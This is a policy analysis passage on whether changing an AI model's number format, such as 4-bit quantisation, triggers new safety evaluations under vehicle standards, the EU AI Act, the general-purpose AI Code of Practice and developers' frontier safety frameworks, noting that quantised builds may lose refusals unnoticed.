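The requirement about environments clearly covers a new processor or runtime, and a careful reader would include 8-bit arithmetic, but the requirements that Hawkins restates do not name number formats. This omission fits the declared scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers the principles of machine learning without focusing on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Developers therefore have to notice for themselves that quantisation belongs on the list of differences.

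In the traffic-sign example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, and the chosen model does so in artificial haze up to a level of 0.5. Because this kind of test is designed to find the point at which the model fails, the model has little or no margin at that level. If quantisation lowered its precision even slightly, the supported haze level might also fall, and the team would have to measure precision across haze levels again.

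UN Regulation No. 156 adds a duty that applies after a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers must run a management system for software updates, including a process for determining whether an update affects a type-approved system. An over-the-air update that changes the braking detector's number format would have to go through that process.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

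The definition does not mention number formats, and whether a change fits it depends on the change's effect and on whether the provider planned it. Article 15 of the Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, so an unplanned conversion to 4 bits would fit the definition if it made a system fall short of either, but a recompilation with identical outputs would not. Cases in between are harder, because the provider may not know whether compliance has changed until it has repeated the tests.

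Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses several such cases. A retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, or receive an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying language model. Lowering the cut-off changes no code or training data but can still alter the risk, as a new scale can for the braking monitor. Schnurr treats all three changes as uncertain and notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment. A provider that expects to requantise could describe the permitted formats and their acceptance limits there, as FDA's change plans allow for medical devices.

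Another of Schnurr's cases closely resembles the monitor problem. A hospital uses one vendor's software to score each patient's risk before surgery. Another vendor's software tracks patients afterwards and sets its alarm thresholds from that score. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But it changes the distribution of scores, so the alarm software may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

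The draft guidelines on classification address part of this difficulty. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. That rule concerns whether a system is high-risk, but it does not specify who must reassess the combined system after one vendor's update. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

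The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law changing these dates took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore bring an older system under the Act by changing it, but it is unclear from the text whether a new number format would count as a significant design change.

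The draft guidelines treat a vehicle's lane-assistance system as a safety component, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and automatic braking would qualify by the same reasoning. But under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products under vehicle type-approval law. The Commission is meant to take those duties into account when it writes rules under that law. Type approval is therefore the more immediate concern for the braking team.

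### What triggers a new evaluation of a general-purpose model

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks them to run light evaluations at trigger points they define in advance. It suggests defining these points in terms of time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to answer requests, and affordances (the tools and access a model has).

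A developer must also update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Possible causes include further training after the main run, access to new tools, more compute per answer and a material change in how people use the model. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It does not have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

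The chapter does not mention quantisation or number formats. Its lists are only examples, so a 4-bit build would count if it materially changed the model's behaviour, but a developer may need to run the new evaluation to find out whether it did. Some builds in Kadadekar's study lost refusals but not text quality, and a developer who checked only their text quality would have seen no grounds for an update.

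The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models has a related weakness. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation, and its developer can skip the six-monthly report updates. To qualify, a model must introduce no materially different risk scenario from a model already accepted as safe, and must score at most negligibly or slightly higher than that model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. It must also have no known difference that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

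The limit on scores guards against new capabilities. A 4-bit build will often score slightly lower than its original and so fall easily within the limit, even if it refuses fewer dangerous requests. The condition about known differences would exclude such a build only if the developer had measured its refusals or had another reason to expect fewer of them. Published results on quantisation arguably provide such a reason, at least for methods such as GPTQ and AWQ.

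The code's definition of a model helps somewhat, because risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones. If a company tested a 16-bit model but served most of its customers a 4-bit build, it could not reasonably leave the 4-bit build out of the assessment, because that build would be widely used.

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly tied new evaluations to growth in capability. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used thresholds of a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's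 *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covered significant changes in how the company deploys a model, if they made an earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable.

None of these triggers is a change of number format. Quantising a finished model would not set off a trigger based on compute, because it uses almost no training compute and usually lowers the model's capability slightly. OpenAI's wording could cover a 4-bit build, but only if someone had already judged that the old safeguards report no longer applied.

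Developers could close the gap without waiting for new rules. The code of practice requires each risk report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A developer could include among these conditions any change of number format, quantisation method or runtime that has not passed a fixed set of refusal and misuse tests on the build customers will use.
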